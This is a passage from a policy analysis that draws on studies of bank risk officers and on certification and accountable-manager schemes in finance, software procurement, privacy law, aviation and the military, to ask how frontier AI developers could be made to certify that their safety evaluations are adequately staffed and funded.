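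The main measure of danger is "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was lower by 5.4% to 13.2% of that average, depending on the statistical method. For a bank with average tail risk, that means an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. In 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits.

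A cautious bank might both lend carefully and hire a strong risk officer, so the officer may not have made any difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that each bank had a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which shaped both its lending and its choice of officers.

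To deal with this, the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent attitude to risk. The link with tail risk remained. But a bank could still have become more cautious at some point, cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer at the same time. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, and again found lower tail risk at banks with a higher predicted index. This method works only if the changes at similar banks had no other connection with a bank's later risks, which is open to question because banks of the same size often have similar businesses and supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk management restrains risk-taking, but accept that it is very hard to separate this effect from changes in a bank's appetite for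 risk.

The evidence is weaker for the officer than for the index as a whole. When the researchers separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis years seemed to be associated mainly with better board oversight. The officer's relative pay was associated with higher profits. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure alone was significantly associated with tail risk.

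In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) studied subprime mortgages, which lenders often sold to investors soon after making them. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay. Lenders could sell these mortgages more easily when the borrower's credit score was at least 620, so the researchers could compare loans just above and just below that score. They measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. Where that share was larger, fewer of the lender's mortgages defaulted.

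The credit-score cutoff is close to a natural experiment in how easily lenders could sell their loans, but it doesn't explain why some lenders paid their risk managers more. A lender that cared about the quality of its loans might have both paid its risk managers more and trained its loan officers better. The study also found that the more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, which is a less comfortable result for anyone drafting a rule.

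### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A risk officer who reports to the chief executive may have to restrain the person who sets their pay. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether this reporting line affected banks' performance. They collected data for 2006 on 372 banks, whose shares lost 38% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. They had details of reporting lines for 85 of the larger banks.

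Share returns, adjusted for differences such as size and capital, were about 24 percentage points higher at the seven banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board than at other banks, and about 28 points lower at the six where the officer reported to the chief executive. These effects are very large, but with so few banks, one or two unusual ones could have changed either result a good deal. The reported statistics imply a plausible range of about 7 to 41 points for the benefit of reporting to the board, and from almost nothing to 55 points for the harm of reporting to the chief executive.

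The reporting lines already existed in 2006, so the crisis can't have caused them. But a cautious board may both want to hear from the risk officer directly and keep the bank out of dangerous markets, and Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid way to correct for such hidden differences between banks.

Their other results suggest caution about relying on formal structures. Giving the risk officer a seat on the bank's executive board made no significant difference. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, while each meeting the committee held per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to be better than no committee, and the average one met about four times. Banks with more independent directors and more directors with a background in finance did no better, and by some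 measures did worse, perhaps because their boards had pushed for the risks that shareholders wanted. Reporting directly to the board may therefore do little for safety at a developer whose directors want a fast release as much as its chief executive does.

Later research hasn't settled the question. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of the field, concludes that it is unclear what makes a bank's risk management strong, and that the limited evidence points to how the bank is governed overall. If so, it is easier to require a company by law to appoint an officer than to give that officer influence. In a 2017 article in the *American Sociological Review*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin followed 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and linked the appointment of chief risk officers to larger holdings of new, complex derivatives. One of their explanations is that traders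 policed themselves less once risk had become somebody else's job. But banks may have hired risk officers because they already planned to buy more derivatives, so this study has the same problem of cause and effect. Still, a developer's researchers could police themselves less after a head of safety is appointed, as the traders may have done.

### Silicon Valley Bank's empty chair

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months, from April 2022 until around the end of the year. During those months, interest rates rose quickly and the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds lost value. It collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

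The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, describes problems that began before the vacancy. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it did have a chief risk officer, who evidently didn't stop the breaches. In April 2022 it changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. A risk officer with enough authority might have objected to the change.

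Executives can at least easily certify whether a post is filled, because that requires no judgment about what is "adequate". But a certification covering only the day of signing would have missed this vacancy, because the new risk officer was in place when the bank's executives signed their Sarbanes-Oxley certifications in late February 2023. Legal claims did reach the bank's leaders in this case. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, sued 17 of its former executives and directors, including the chief executive.

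### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank is the best-documented case of a company underfunding a control function. In October 2024 it agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with four US agencies, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). As part of its guilty plea, it accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, a long account of what had gone wrong. The individuals in that account are anonymous and were not parties to the plea, so they might dispute how it describes their roles.

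On paper the bank had much of what a regulator would look for, including an experienced compliance officer, written policies and monitoring software. The software checked customers' transactions against rules, called scenarios, and raised alerts about suspicious activity for analysts to review. Adding scenarios produced more alerts, which required more analysts. TD's senior executives expected every department to keep its costs level from year to year, under what they called a "flat cost paradigm". The US anti-money-laundering programme cost less in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26%.

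As a result, the bank added no new scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, and removed at least nine. From January 2018 to April 2024, its software did not check 92% of transactions by number, worth $18.3 trillion. For much of the period, one employee handled the thousands of requests a year to close suspicious accounts, and customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts that the bank had already decided were too risky to keep. Three criminal networks together laundered more than $670 million.

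TD had plenty of warnings. In 2013 regulators fined it $37.5 million over an earlier failure, and the head of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) publicly criticised the bank's "poorly resourced and trained staff". TD's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found the bank's monitoring technology insufficient in 2018. Internal auditors reported problems in 2018 and 2020, and three sets of consultants did so between 2018 and 2021. In 2019 the chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the senior executive responsible for the overall budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget stayed much the same.

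Suppose TD had needed a signed statement at the end of 2019 that its money-laundering controls had adequate resources.

| Possible signatory | Power over the budget | What the person knew | Could they have signed honestly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of US money-laundering compliance | Drew up the US budget, but needed approval for it and for all hiring | Had joined a meeting that postponed monitoring projects to save money | Very doubtful |
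| Chief anti-money-laundering officer | Set the group's budget for this work, under pressure to keep it flat | Had written about the "historical underspend" | No |
| Senior executive responsible for the overall budget | Could presumably have sought more money | Had received that email | Not without looking into it |
| Chief executive | Had the most power over the flat-cost policy | Unclear; top executives and the boards knew of some regulators' and auditors' findings | Perhaps, if nobody had passed on the email |

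The chief executive has the most power to fix the problem but is also the most likely to be able to sign in good faith without knowing about it, which is the argument for requiring the signatory to make inquiries. A supporting certification from the chief anti-money-laundering officer would have told the final signatory about the underspending, if the officer had been willing to report it again there.

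That willingness is doubtful, because both compliance chiefs boasted in their self-assessments of staying within the flat budget. It was their staff who asked for more people to close accounts. Employees also proposed better monitoring several times, but managers in the compliance department rejected or shelved the ideas. A head of safety whose performance review rewards thrift could turn down requests in the same way and then certify that the team had everything it had asked for. An AI developer's signatory would need to see the evaluation teams' original requests, before the head of safety cut any of them.

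The plea agreement contains something close to a resourcing certification. When the bank's probation ends, three chief executives from different parts of the group, two senior anti-money-laundering officers and a chief risk officer must certify that the compliance programme meets a list of commitments. These include adequate staff to identify and report suspicious activity, and a routine assessment of what resources the programme needs and whether the bank has committed them. The certificate counts as a statement to the federal government, so a deliberate lie would be a crime. The chief executives sign alongside the officers who depend on them for funding. The certificate's main weakness as a model is that they sign it only once, years after the failure, when everyone involved knows that prosecutors are watching.

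### Thomas Haider and the Wells Fargo officers

By October 2024, prosecutors had charged two TD Bank employees over involvement in one of the laundering schemes, according to Rev's transcript, *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*. In two other well-known cases, regulators took action against the executives in charge of controls.

Until 2008, Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, which transfers money through shops and other outlets. Fraudsters used some of the outlets to collect money from their victims. In December 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider personally and asked a court to enforce it and bar him from the industry. It alleged that he had failed to cut off outlets that MoneyGram's own staff had linked to fraud, and had kept their information from reaching the analysts who reported suspicious activity. Haider argued that the penalty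 for running an inadequate programme applied only to companies, but a federal judge rejected that argument in January 2016. In May 2017 Haider settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters, and accepted responsibility for some of the failures.

The Wells Fargo cases arose from a sales scandal that became public in 2016, in which staff under pressure to meet targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. The OCC took action against 11 former executives. Three of them, who had worked in risk and audit, contested the charges. In January 2025 the OCC found that Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the branch business, had failed to credibly challenge the bonus scheme that encouraged the misconduct (OCC, 2025). Banking Dive reports that the agency faulted David Julian, the chief auditor, for not planning audits that would have detected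 the misconduct and for not escalating it. The OCC also penalised Paul McLinko, who had worked in audit. All three appealed, and the penalties were later cut to almost nothing.

| Former officer | Penalty the OCC proposed in 2020 | Penalty it imposed in January 2025 | Penalty after settlement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson (risk) | $5 million | $10 million | None |
| David Julian (audit) | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
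| Paul McLinko (audit) | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that the two auditors settled without admitting the findings. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that Russ Anderson settled shortly before an appeal court was due to hear arguments in her case. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that the agency had restricted her from working in banking and that she had lost millions of dollars in pay. Despite her losses, little of the fines survived, which is a reason to doubt that personal fines will deter control officers. Banking Dive links the retreat to a wider change of policy under the Trump administration, so the outcome may have depended more on who ran the agency than on the evidence.

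### When the officer can't set the budget

These cases don't show regulators punishing someone for asking for resources and being refused. FinCEN mainly faulted Haider for not using powers he already had. The OCC accused Russ Anderson and Julian of failing to challenge or escalate misconduct, and doing so takes courage more than money. More senior Wells Fargo executives were also punished. The chief executive, John Stumpf, paid $17.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from banking. The head of the branch business, Carrie Tolstedt, received a ban, heavy penalties and a criminal sentence of probation with six months of home confinement.

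The danger is greater for a resourcing certification because the head of safety usually doesn't control the resources. Suppose the law requires only the head of safety to sign. The chief executive refuses a request for 30 more testers and gains $2 million from the earlier release this allows. If a false signature has a 20% chance of being proved and carries a $10 million penalty, the head of safety's expected loss is $2 million. The chief executive's expected loss is zero, whatever the penalty. A higher penalty would make the head of safety more likely to refuse to sign, which helps only if a refusal has consequences for the chief executive.

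Liability can also discourage people from asking for resources. The email about TD's "historical underspend" is now some of the clearest evidence that its author knew about the problem. A head of safety who learned from this might raise shortages only in conversation, or ask for no more than the chief executive was likely to approve, leaving the company without the records that a certification needs. A rule could reverse this incentive by counting a prompt written request in the officer's favour, as a British regulator might when deciding whether a manager took reasonable steps. The rule would also need to hold whoever refuses the request accountable, which is one argument for requiring two signatures.

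It makes more sense to divide duties according to who can carry them out than to exempt control officers altogether. The head of safety would be responsible for reporting what the work needs, and the chief executive or board for providing it. A head of safety with a generous budget can still choose weak tests or hide bad results, and should be answerable for that.

Switzerland's rules for banks, published by KPMG as *FINMA Circular 2017/01 corporate governance banks*, make the board responsible for ensuring that the bank has adequate staff and other resources. The board also appoints and removes the chief risk officer, so a chief executive can't dismiss one for asking for too much. Credit Suisse operated under these rules and still lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, collapsed after repeatedly exceeding the bank's risk limits.

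## Signed statements and named managers outside finance

From 2024 the US government asked software suppliers to sign a statement that they developed their products securely. It dropped the requirement in January 2026, before anyone had systematically checked whether the statements were true. California's privacy rules also require executives to sign statements, under penalty of perjury, but the first filings aren't due until 2028. European aviation law relies more on a named manager with authority over money, and on inspectors who regularly check whether the work is properly staffed. The British armed forces adopted a similar system after a fatal crash in 2006, which an official review linked to cost-cutting and a safety document that few people had read critically.

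### What software suppliers signed

In 2020, hackers got into several US agencies through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds. A presidential order of May 2021 required agencies to use only software whose suppliers attested to secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the form for these attestations and released it on 11 March 2024, almost three years after the order (*Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, 2024).

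The supplier's chief executive had to sign, or an employee with authority to bind the company. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that earlier versions did not allow this kind of delegation. According to GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), the General Services Administration's copy of the form, the signer attested that the company:

1. built its software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring;
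2. made a good-faith effort to manage the security of its own code and of other companies' components;
3. kept records of where the code came from "to the greatest extent feasible";
4. checked for vulnerabilities before each release and had a process for dealing with them.

The government had qualified the whole statement with "to the best of my knowledge", the kind of wording a supplier's lawyers would have wanted. An investigator could have tested the claim about multi-factor authentication fairly easily, but would have struggled to show that a company's record-keeping fell short of what was feasible. The form did not mention security staff or budgets.

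A supplier that couldn't attest to everything could list the missing practices, explain how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan to adopt them. This resembles a qualified certification. But the agency buying the software then had to ask the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for an extension or waiver, so a supplier that admitted gaps made extra work for its customer.

Instead of a signed statement, a supplier could attach an assessment by an approved outside body. A company with poor practices would presumably have preferred to sign.

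### Forms that nobody had to verify

An agency could start using the software once it had a signed form. The supplier did not have to send any evidence with it.

The Biden administration's January 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), observed that some suppliers committed to security practices but left well-known flaws in their products. The order would have required suppliers to send CISA supporting records with their attestations. CISA would have checked a sample, the government would have published the results with suppliers' names, and attestations that failed could have gone to the Attorney General.

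The sampling never began because President Trump cancelled the plan in June 2025, before CISA was required to set it up. That requirement would have taken effect only after a change to federal contracting rules, around mid-July even if every agency had met its deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told clients that agencies still had to collect the forms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* notes that the original scheme was incomplete, with three changes to contracting rules still pending.

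At least one safety regulator stopped trying to collect missing forms. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Performance Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Implementation* recommended that the nuclear regulator follow the rule by obtaining the attestations it lacked, or else by getting plans from the suppliers and a waiver from OMB. The regulator replied in December 2025 that it had decided to stop pursuing the attestations and accept the remaining risk.

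### A false statement to a customer

According to a warning on the form, a wilfully false answer could be a federal crime. The more practical threat was the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, pointed this out to contractors when CISA published the form. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance, so executives can't protect the company by deliberately not asking whether its answers are true.

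No reported case seems to have rested on the form itself. The closest is a July 2025 settlement with Illumina over earlier sales of genetic sequencing machines. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company falsely told agencies that its software met cybersecurity standards. The government also alleged that Illumina had failed to properly support and resource the people, systems and processes responsible for product security, which makes the case more relevant to a resourcing certification than the form was. The settlement included no finding of liability, so no court decided how much support would have been proper.

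The case began when Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, sued on the government's behalf. She received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. Paying insiders could help a certification rule a good deal. An outside examiner has to find the shortfall and prove that the signatory knew about it, and someone who sat in the budget meetings may help with both. But the company paid the settlement, as companies have done in New York's cybersecurity cases, and the Justice Department announced no penalty for any executive.

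### Why the White House dropped the form

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that the old policy kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not address insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance it wants from suppliers and may keep using the form.

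Trade groups welcomed the decision. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance told Cybersecurity Dive that the form had been hard to implement consistently and had diverted resources from managing real risks. Ari Schwartz, of the law firm Venable, said some agencies sent their own follow-up questions and others asked companies to vouch for products long after support for them had ended. In *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objected that the policy made software producers liable before anyone had established which practices work.

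Defenders of the form doubted it was much of a burden. The government estimated that it took 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, though a supplier with many products might have needed to complete several forms. Lipner, who heads SAFECode, an industry body for software security, wrote that any company with a mature security programme would already have the necessary records, and that one form for the whole government saved suppliers from answering each agency separately. His group's main concern was that the form covered too few practices. Nicholas Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, called the withdrawal "an unequivocal step backward" because nothing replaced the form.

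James Lewis, another former official, argued that the real burden was suppliers' fear of liability for misrepresenting their products. If he is right, companies disliked the signature because it put pressure on them. The complaints about paperwork could also be sincere, since a company that takes a signed statement seriously will spend far more than three hours checking it.

"Unproven" was a fair description, since nobody seems to have measured whether suppliers had fewer vulnerabilities or fixed them faster after signing. But OMB offered no evidence that the form had failed either, and the sample checks cancelled in June 2025 would have been the obvious way to find out. The form's short life also shows the risk of creating such a requirement without a statute, which only Congress can repeal. One administration created the requirement by order and memorandum, and the next removed it with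 a two-page memorandum.

### California's privacy certifications

California has gone further on personal liability. Regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, listed in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, require many businesses to assess the privacy risks of what they do with personal data and to have their cybersecurity audited every year. An executive must certify to the agency that each has been done.

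Sections 7124 and 7157 of the regulations describe the signatory in almost identical terms. The signatory must be a member of the executive management team who is directly responsible for compliance with the audit or assessment requirement, knows enough about the work to give accurate information, and has authority to submit the filing. That person need not be the chief executive or control the security budget. According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements to Complete Cybersecurity Audits*, an earlier draft would have required a board member, or the highest-ranking executive if there was no board, to sign and to state that they had reviewed and understood the audit's findings.

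For the cybersecurity audit, myctrl.tools' *7124(d)(4)* requires the executive to declare under penalty of perjury that the information submitted is "true and correct" and that the company never tried to influence the auditor. The risk assessment filing includes a declaration, also under penalty of perjury, that the company conducted the required assessments and that the information submitted is true.

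The regulations prescribe the wording of both declarations, and neither includes "to the best of my knowledge". An executive who signed such an unqualified statement without checking that it was true would be taking a real risk, as under SB 1047's perjury clause. *Executives to Face Perjury Charges for Company Data Practices*, a blog post by the law firm Kelley Kronenberg, warns that negligence alone could lead to a conviction. This is probably exaggerated, because perjury must be wilful. The post also says companies are responding by having the heads of departments such as IT and marketing first sign supporting certifications for their own areas.

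The executive's certification is fairly narrow. LexBlog stresses that the signer isn't promising every security control works. An executive could truthfully certify an audit that found the security team badly understaffed, and the agency wouldn't automatically learn of the finding, because the business doesn't have to submit the report (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*). The risk assessment filing is also a summary, though the agency can ask for the full reports.

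The audit behind the signature is stronger. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the work under review, and under *7122(d)* on myctrl.tools, no finding may rest mainly on management's assertions or attestations. So the regulator that drafted one of the strictest executive declarations in American law didn't trust management's signed word as evidence of a company's security.

### When an AI developer is covered

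The audit rule applies to a business with more than about $26.6 million in yearly revenue that handles the personal data of at least 250,000 Californian consumers or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 consumers. It also applies to any covered business that earns half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The developer of a popular chatbot would easily qualify because of the data in its users' accounts. If its revenue in 2026 exceeds $100 million, its first audit covers 2027 and its first certification is due on 1 April 2028. Smaller businesses have until 2029 or 2030.

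The company must assess privacy risks if it sells or shares personal data, processes sensitive data, or uses automated systems for significant decisions such as hiring or lending. The duty also applies if it trains a system to make those decisions or to recognise people's faces or emotions. A November 2024 draft also covered using personal data to train models capable of generating text, but the agency removed this in 2025. Training a frontier model on personal data therefore doesn't trigger the duty by itself, though a large developer will probably meet one of the other conditions. myctrl.tools' *7157(a)(1)* gives 1 April 2028 as the deadline for reporting assessments from 2026 and 2027.

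These filings concern privacy and data security, so they would not show whether a developer had enough people to test a model for dangerous abilities. But they will be an early test of how executives at some of the same companies behave when they have to sign an unqualified statement. The agency could learn a lot by comparing a sample of the 2028 filings with the full audit reports.

### The manager who can pay for it

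The EU's rules for air operations, Regulation 965/2012, require every airline to appoint an accountable manager with authority to ensure that all its activities can be financed and carried out to the required standard. Companies that maintain aircraft have the same duty under a separate regulation. The accountable manager is usually the chief executive and doesn't have to be a technical expert. Specialists run flight operations, training and maintenance, and report to the accountable manager.

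Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a maintenance company can appoint someone other than its chief executive as accountable manager only if the national aviation authority is satisfied that this person has direct access to the chief executive and sufficient funds. This guards against giving someone the title without the money. The accountable manager also signs a statement in the company's handbook that it will comply with the rules at all times, and a chief executive who isn't the accountable manager must countersign it. A similar rule for AI developers would prevent a company from having its chief technology officer sign for a budget the chief executive had cut, which was possible under SB 1047.

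Inspectors can judge whether a budget is adequate by checking whether the required work is getting done. An aircraft's maintenance programme lists the tasks and how often each is due, so an inspector can compare it with the maintenance records. Inspectors can also compare the staffing plan with the people actually on shift. Overdue inspections, missing tools, lapsed training and repeatedly postponed repairs are signs that money is short.

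The rules also bring shortages to the manager's attention between inspections. Maintenance companies must plan their staffing against the expected work, and under EASA's guidance a shortfall of more than 25% in a month, in any one function, is significant enough to report to the accountable manager. If a team needs 2,000 hours for inspections in May and has 1,400 available, the shortfall is 30% and the manager should be told. An AI developer could use a similar trigger for evaluations, comparing testers' hours and compute with the plan for each model.

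National authorities normally inspect the whole company over a cycle of up to two years, which they can lengthen for a company with a good record or shorten for one with a poor record. The cycle includes meetings with the accountable manager. For a less serious breach, the authority sets a deadline for correction, initially no more than three months. For a breach that seriously endangers safety, it must immediately suspend or restrict the company's approval until the company has fixed the problem. Having no accountable manager counts as this more serious kind of breach.

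### When an airline runs short of money

Airlines also need an operating licence, which depends on their finances. Under Regulation 1008/2008, a new airline must show that it can cover three months of costs without income. If clear signs of financial trouble appear later, the licensing authority must examine the airline's finances and review the licence within three months. It must suspend or revoke the licence if it no longer believes the airline can meet its obligations for the next 12 months. It can instead grant a temporary licence of up to a year while the airline reorganises, but only if safety is not at risk.

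This check catches airlines that are going bankrupt. A profitable airline can still underfund maintenance, and only the safety inspectors would notice. Underfunded safety work at a frontier developer would more often resemble the second case, because the company would have the money but spend it on something else.

The accountable manager's contribution to aviation's excellent safety record is hard to separate from other safeguards, because airlines also have detailed technical rules, licensed staff, compulsory incident reporting and independent crash investigators. The United States required large airlines to have a similar "accountable executive", who controls the airline's money and staff, only by 2018. Those airlines already had a very good record by then, so the role doesn't seem to be indispensable.

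Having a named accountable manager is not sufficient either. In August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios failed to pressurise, the crew lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died when it crashed in Greece. The joint European rules of the time already called for an accountable manager. Greek investigators attributed the immediate causes mainly to crew errors, but they also found long-standing deficiencies in the airline's organisation and safety culture. Numerous audits had recorded these problems, but the Cypriot regulator, which had the power to ground the airline, had not responded adequately.

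### The Nimrod's paper safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft based on a 1940s airliner design, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the wider causes in the *Nimrod Review* (2009).

The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved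 the work when it should not have, and the ministry's team had delegated the task to someone too junior. Most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

Three organisations had therefore accepted a document that failed to deal with the danger most likely to have destroyed the aircraft. A chief executive who relied on supporting certifications of that quality would have been wrongly reassured by all three.

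Haddon-Cave traced part of the failure to cost-cutting. After a 1998 defence review, the military's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while going through repeated reorganisations. He concluded from documents and interviews that these pressures distracted senior people from airworthiness and weakened the system for protecting it. This is a judgement about causes, and the Nimrod's design flaws were decades older than the cuts. The cuts mattered because the safety case was the best chance to find those flaws, and the organisation that commissioned it had other priorities.

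### Duty holders

The Ministry of Defence set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010 and made named officers personally accountable for the safety of the aircraft under their command. These "duty holders" form a chain of three levels, from the commander of a base or force up to the head of the service. Each must ensure that risks to life are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In British practice, that means paying for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test is much tougher than the FRONTIER Act's, which compares total benefits with total risk.

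A duty holder who lacks the money to make an aircraft safe can refer the risk to the next level up or stop flying. In April 2014, for example, the RAF grounded all of its air cadets' gliders because it could not be sure they were airworthy. Most stayed on the ground for years, and in 2016 the government decided to keep a much smaller fleet. But stopping was relatively easy because nobody was losing revenue. A head of safety who halted the release of a profitable model would face far more resistance.

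Duty holders also have less financial power than an airline's accountable manager, because ministers and senior officials set the defence budget and other parts of the ministry buy the aircraft. The duty holders' power to stop flying partly compensates for this, since those who control the money must then either pay for a fix or go without the aircraft.

### Signature or spending power

The four arrangements place the duty and the checks quite differently.

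| Arrangement | Who answers | Power over money | Outside check | If resources fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software form, 2024 to 2026 | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive: yes; delegate: perhaps not | None required | Nothing unless it affects a listed practice |
| California cybersecurity certification | Executive responsible for the audit | Not required | Independent audit, which may be internal; report not filed | The audit may record it |
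| Accountable manager | Usually the chief executive | Required | Inspections by the aviation authority | Correct by a deadline, or lose the approval |
| Military duty holder | Named commander | Partial | Military Aviation Authority | Refer the risk upward or stop flying |

Suppose an evaluation team has 30% fewer testers than its plan requires. Under something like the software form, the chief executive's delegate could sign to the best of their knowledge, and the shortage might never come up. Under the aviation model, the plan would show the gap within a month, the person who could pay for more testers would have to respond, and an inspector could later ask what they did. None of this would require proving that anyone lied. The aviation model therefore looks much more likely to change what a company spends, although no study compares the two directly.

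Aviation's approach depends on things that frontier AI lacks, above all a detailed standard from outside the company. An airline can't shorten its list of maintenance tasks because it is short of mechanics, since the authority has to approve the maintenance programme. A developer usually writes its own safety framework, so it can promise fewer evaluations. Aviation authorities can also stop an airline from operating, whereas American developers don't need a licence to train or release a model.

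A two-year inspection cycle would also be too slow for AI developers. It works for airlines because their fleets and procedures change slowly, but a developer might release several major models between inspections, and the inspector would learn of an understaffed evaluation long after the model had reached the public. Inspections would have to follow the release schedule, with at least a short check of staffing and unfinished tests before each major launch.

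## How a safety resourcing certification could be written

In a workable certification, executives would certify that the developer has enough people, compute and time to do the safety work it has promised. An inspector could check this by comparing the safety plan with a staff list, but someone outside the company would also have to judge whether the company had promised enough. The chief executive and the head of safety should probably both sign, each for the part they control, once before testing starts and again before release. Minimum spending requirements, audits, liability and whistleblower protection could each make up for a limitation of signed certification.

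### Comparing the work with the people

A developer can check whether it has enough resources for the safety work it has promised, even though, as critics often object, nobody knows how much safety work is enough overall. Its safety framework commits it to certain evaluations before it releases a model. The head of safety can list them, estimate what each one needs, and compare the total with what the company has assigned. If the company has assigned too little to finish the list, its safety work is under-resourced by its own standard.

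In an invented example, a framework requires ten evaluations before a release, and each takes 300 staff-hours, or 3,000 in total. The company has 12 evaluators who can each spend 30 hours a week on testing, and the schedule allows six weeks.

12 × 30 × 6 = 2,160 hours

2,160 / 3,000 = 72%

The team could finish seven evaluations and barely start an eighth. The company could close the 840-hour gap by adding five evaluators, since 17 people would supply 3,060 hours in six weeks, or by keeping the 12 and extending testing to about eight and a third weeks. New staff rarely work at full speed straight away, though. If each spent the first two weeks training, the company would need seven new evaluators, not five.

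A total can also hide a shortage of one skill. Suppose three of the ten evaluations concern biological weapons, only specialists can run them, and the team has two specialists. After the company adds five general evaluators, its position might look like this:

| Resource | Needed | Available | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evaluators | 3,000 hours | 3,060 hours | 102% |
| Biology specialists | 900 hours | 360 hours | 40% |
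| Compute | 50,000 chip-hours | 60,000 chip-hours | 120% |

The figure to certify is the lowest one, 40%, because spare compute can't replace a biologist.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of 300 hours, and a head of safety under pressure could make any team look sufficient by estimating too low. A rule could require the company to use the times recorded for its last release instead. If those evaluations took 400 hours on average, the work needs 4,000 hours and the original 12 people cover only 54% of it.

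AI agents could lower the estimate. If they did half the work, each evaluation would need 150 staff-hours and the original team would have time to spare. That may be a real improvement, but the company should have to show that the automated tests find what the manual ones found, for instance by running both on an older model.

### If the developer shortens its list

A developer could cheat by testing less to improve its certification. In the same example, if it removes three evaluations from its framework, the remaining seven need 2,100 hours, and the 12 evaluators cover 103% of the work.

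Many advocacy groups think developers shouldn't write their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a September letter asking Senate leaders to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. Government standards would largely solve this problem. Until they exist, a certification rule could at least make a weaker framework visible. The developer would list every evaluation it had dropped, merged or shortened since its last major release, with the reasons, and the head of safety would state whether lack of resources was one of them.

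A regulator could also build a minimum list from what developers already do. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the best commitments in the industry to inform standards for every company. If four of five developers test for a certain danger, the fifth would need a good reason not to. A careful developer might welcome this because its rivals would have to match its spending. This approach would fail if all five dropped the same test, which is one reason for a regulator or licensed verifier to have its own experts.

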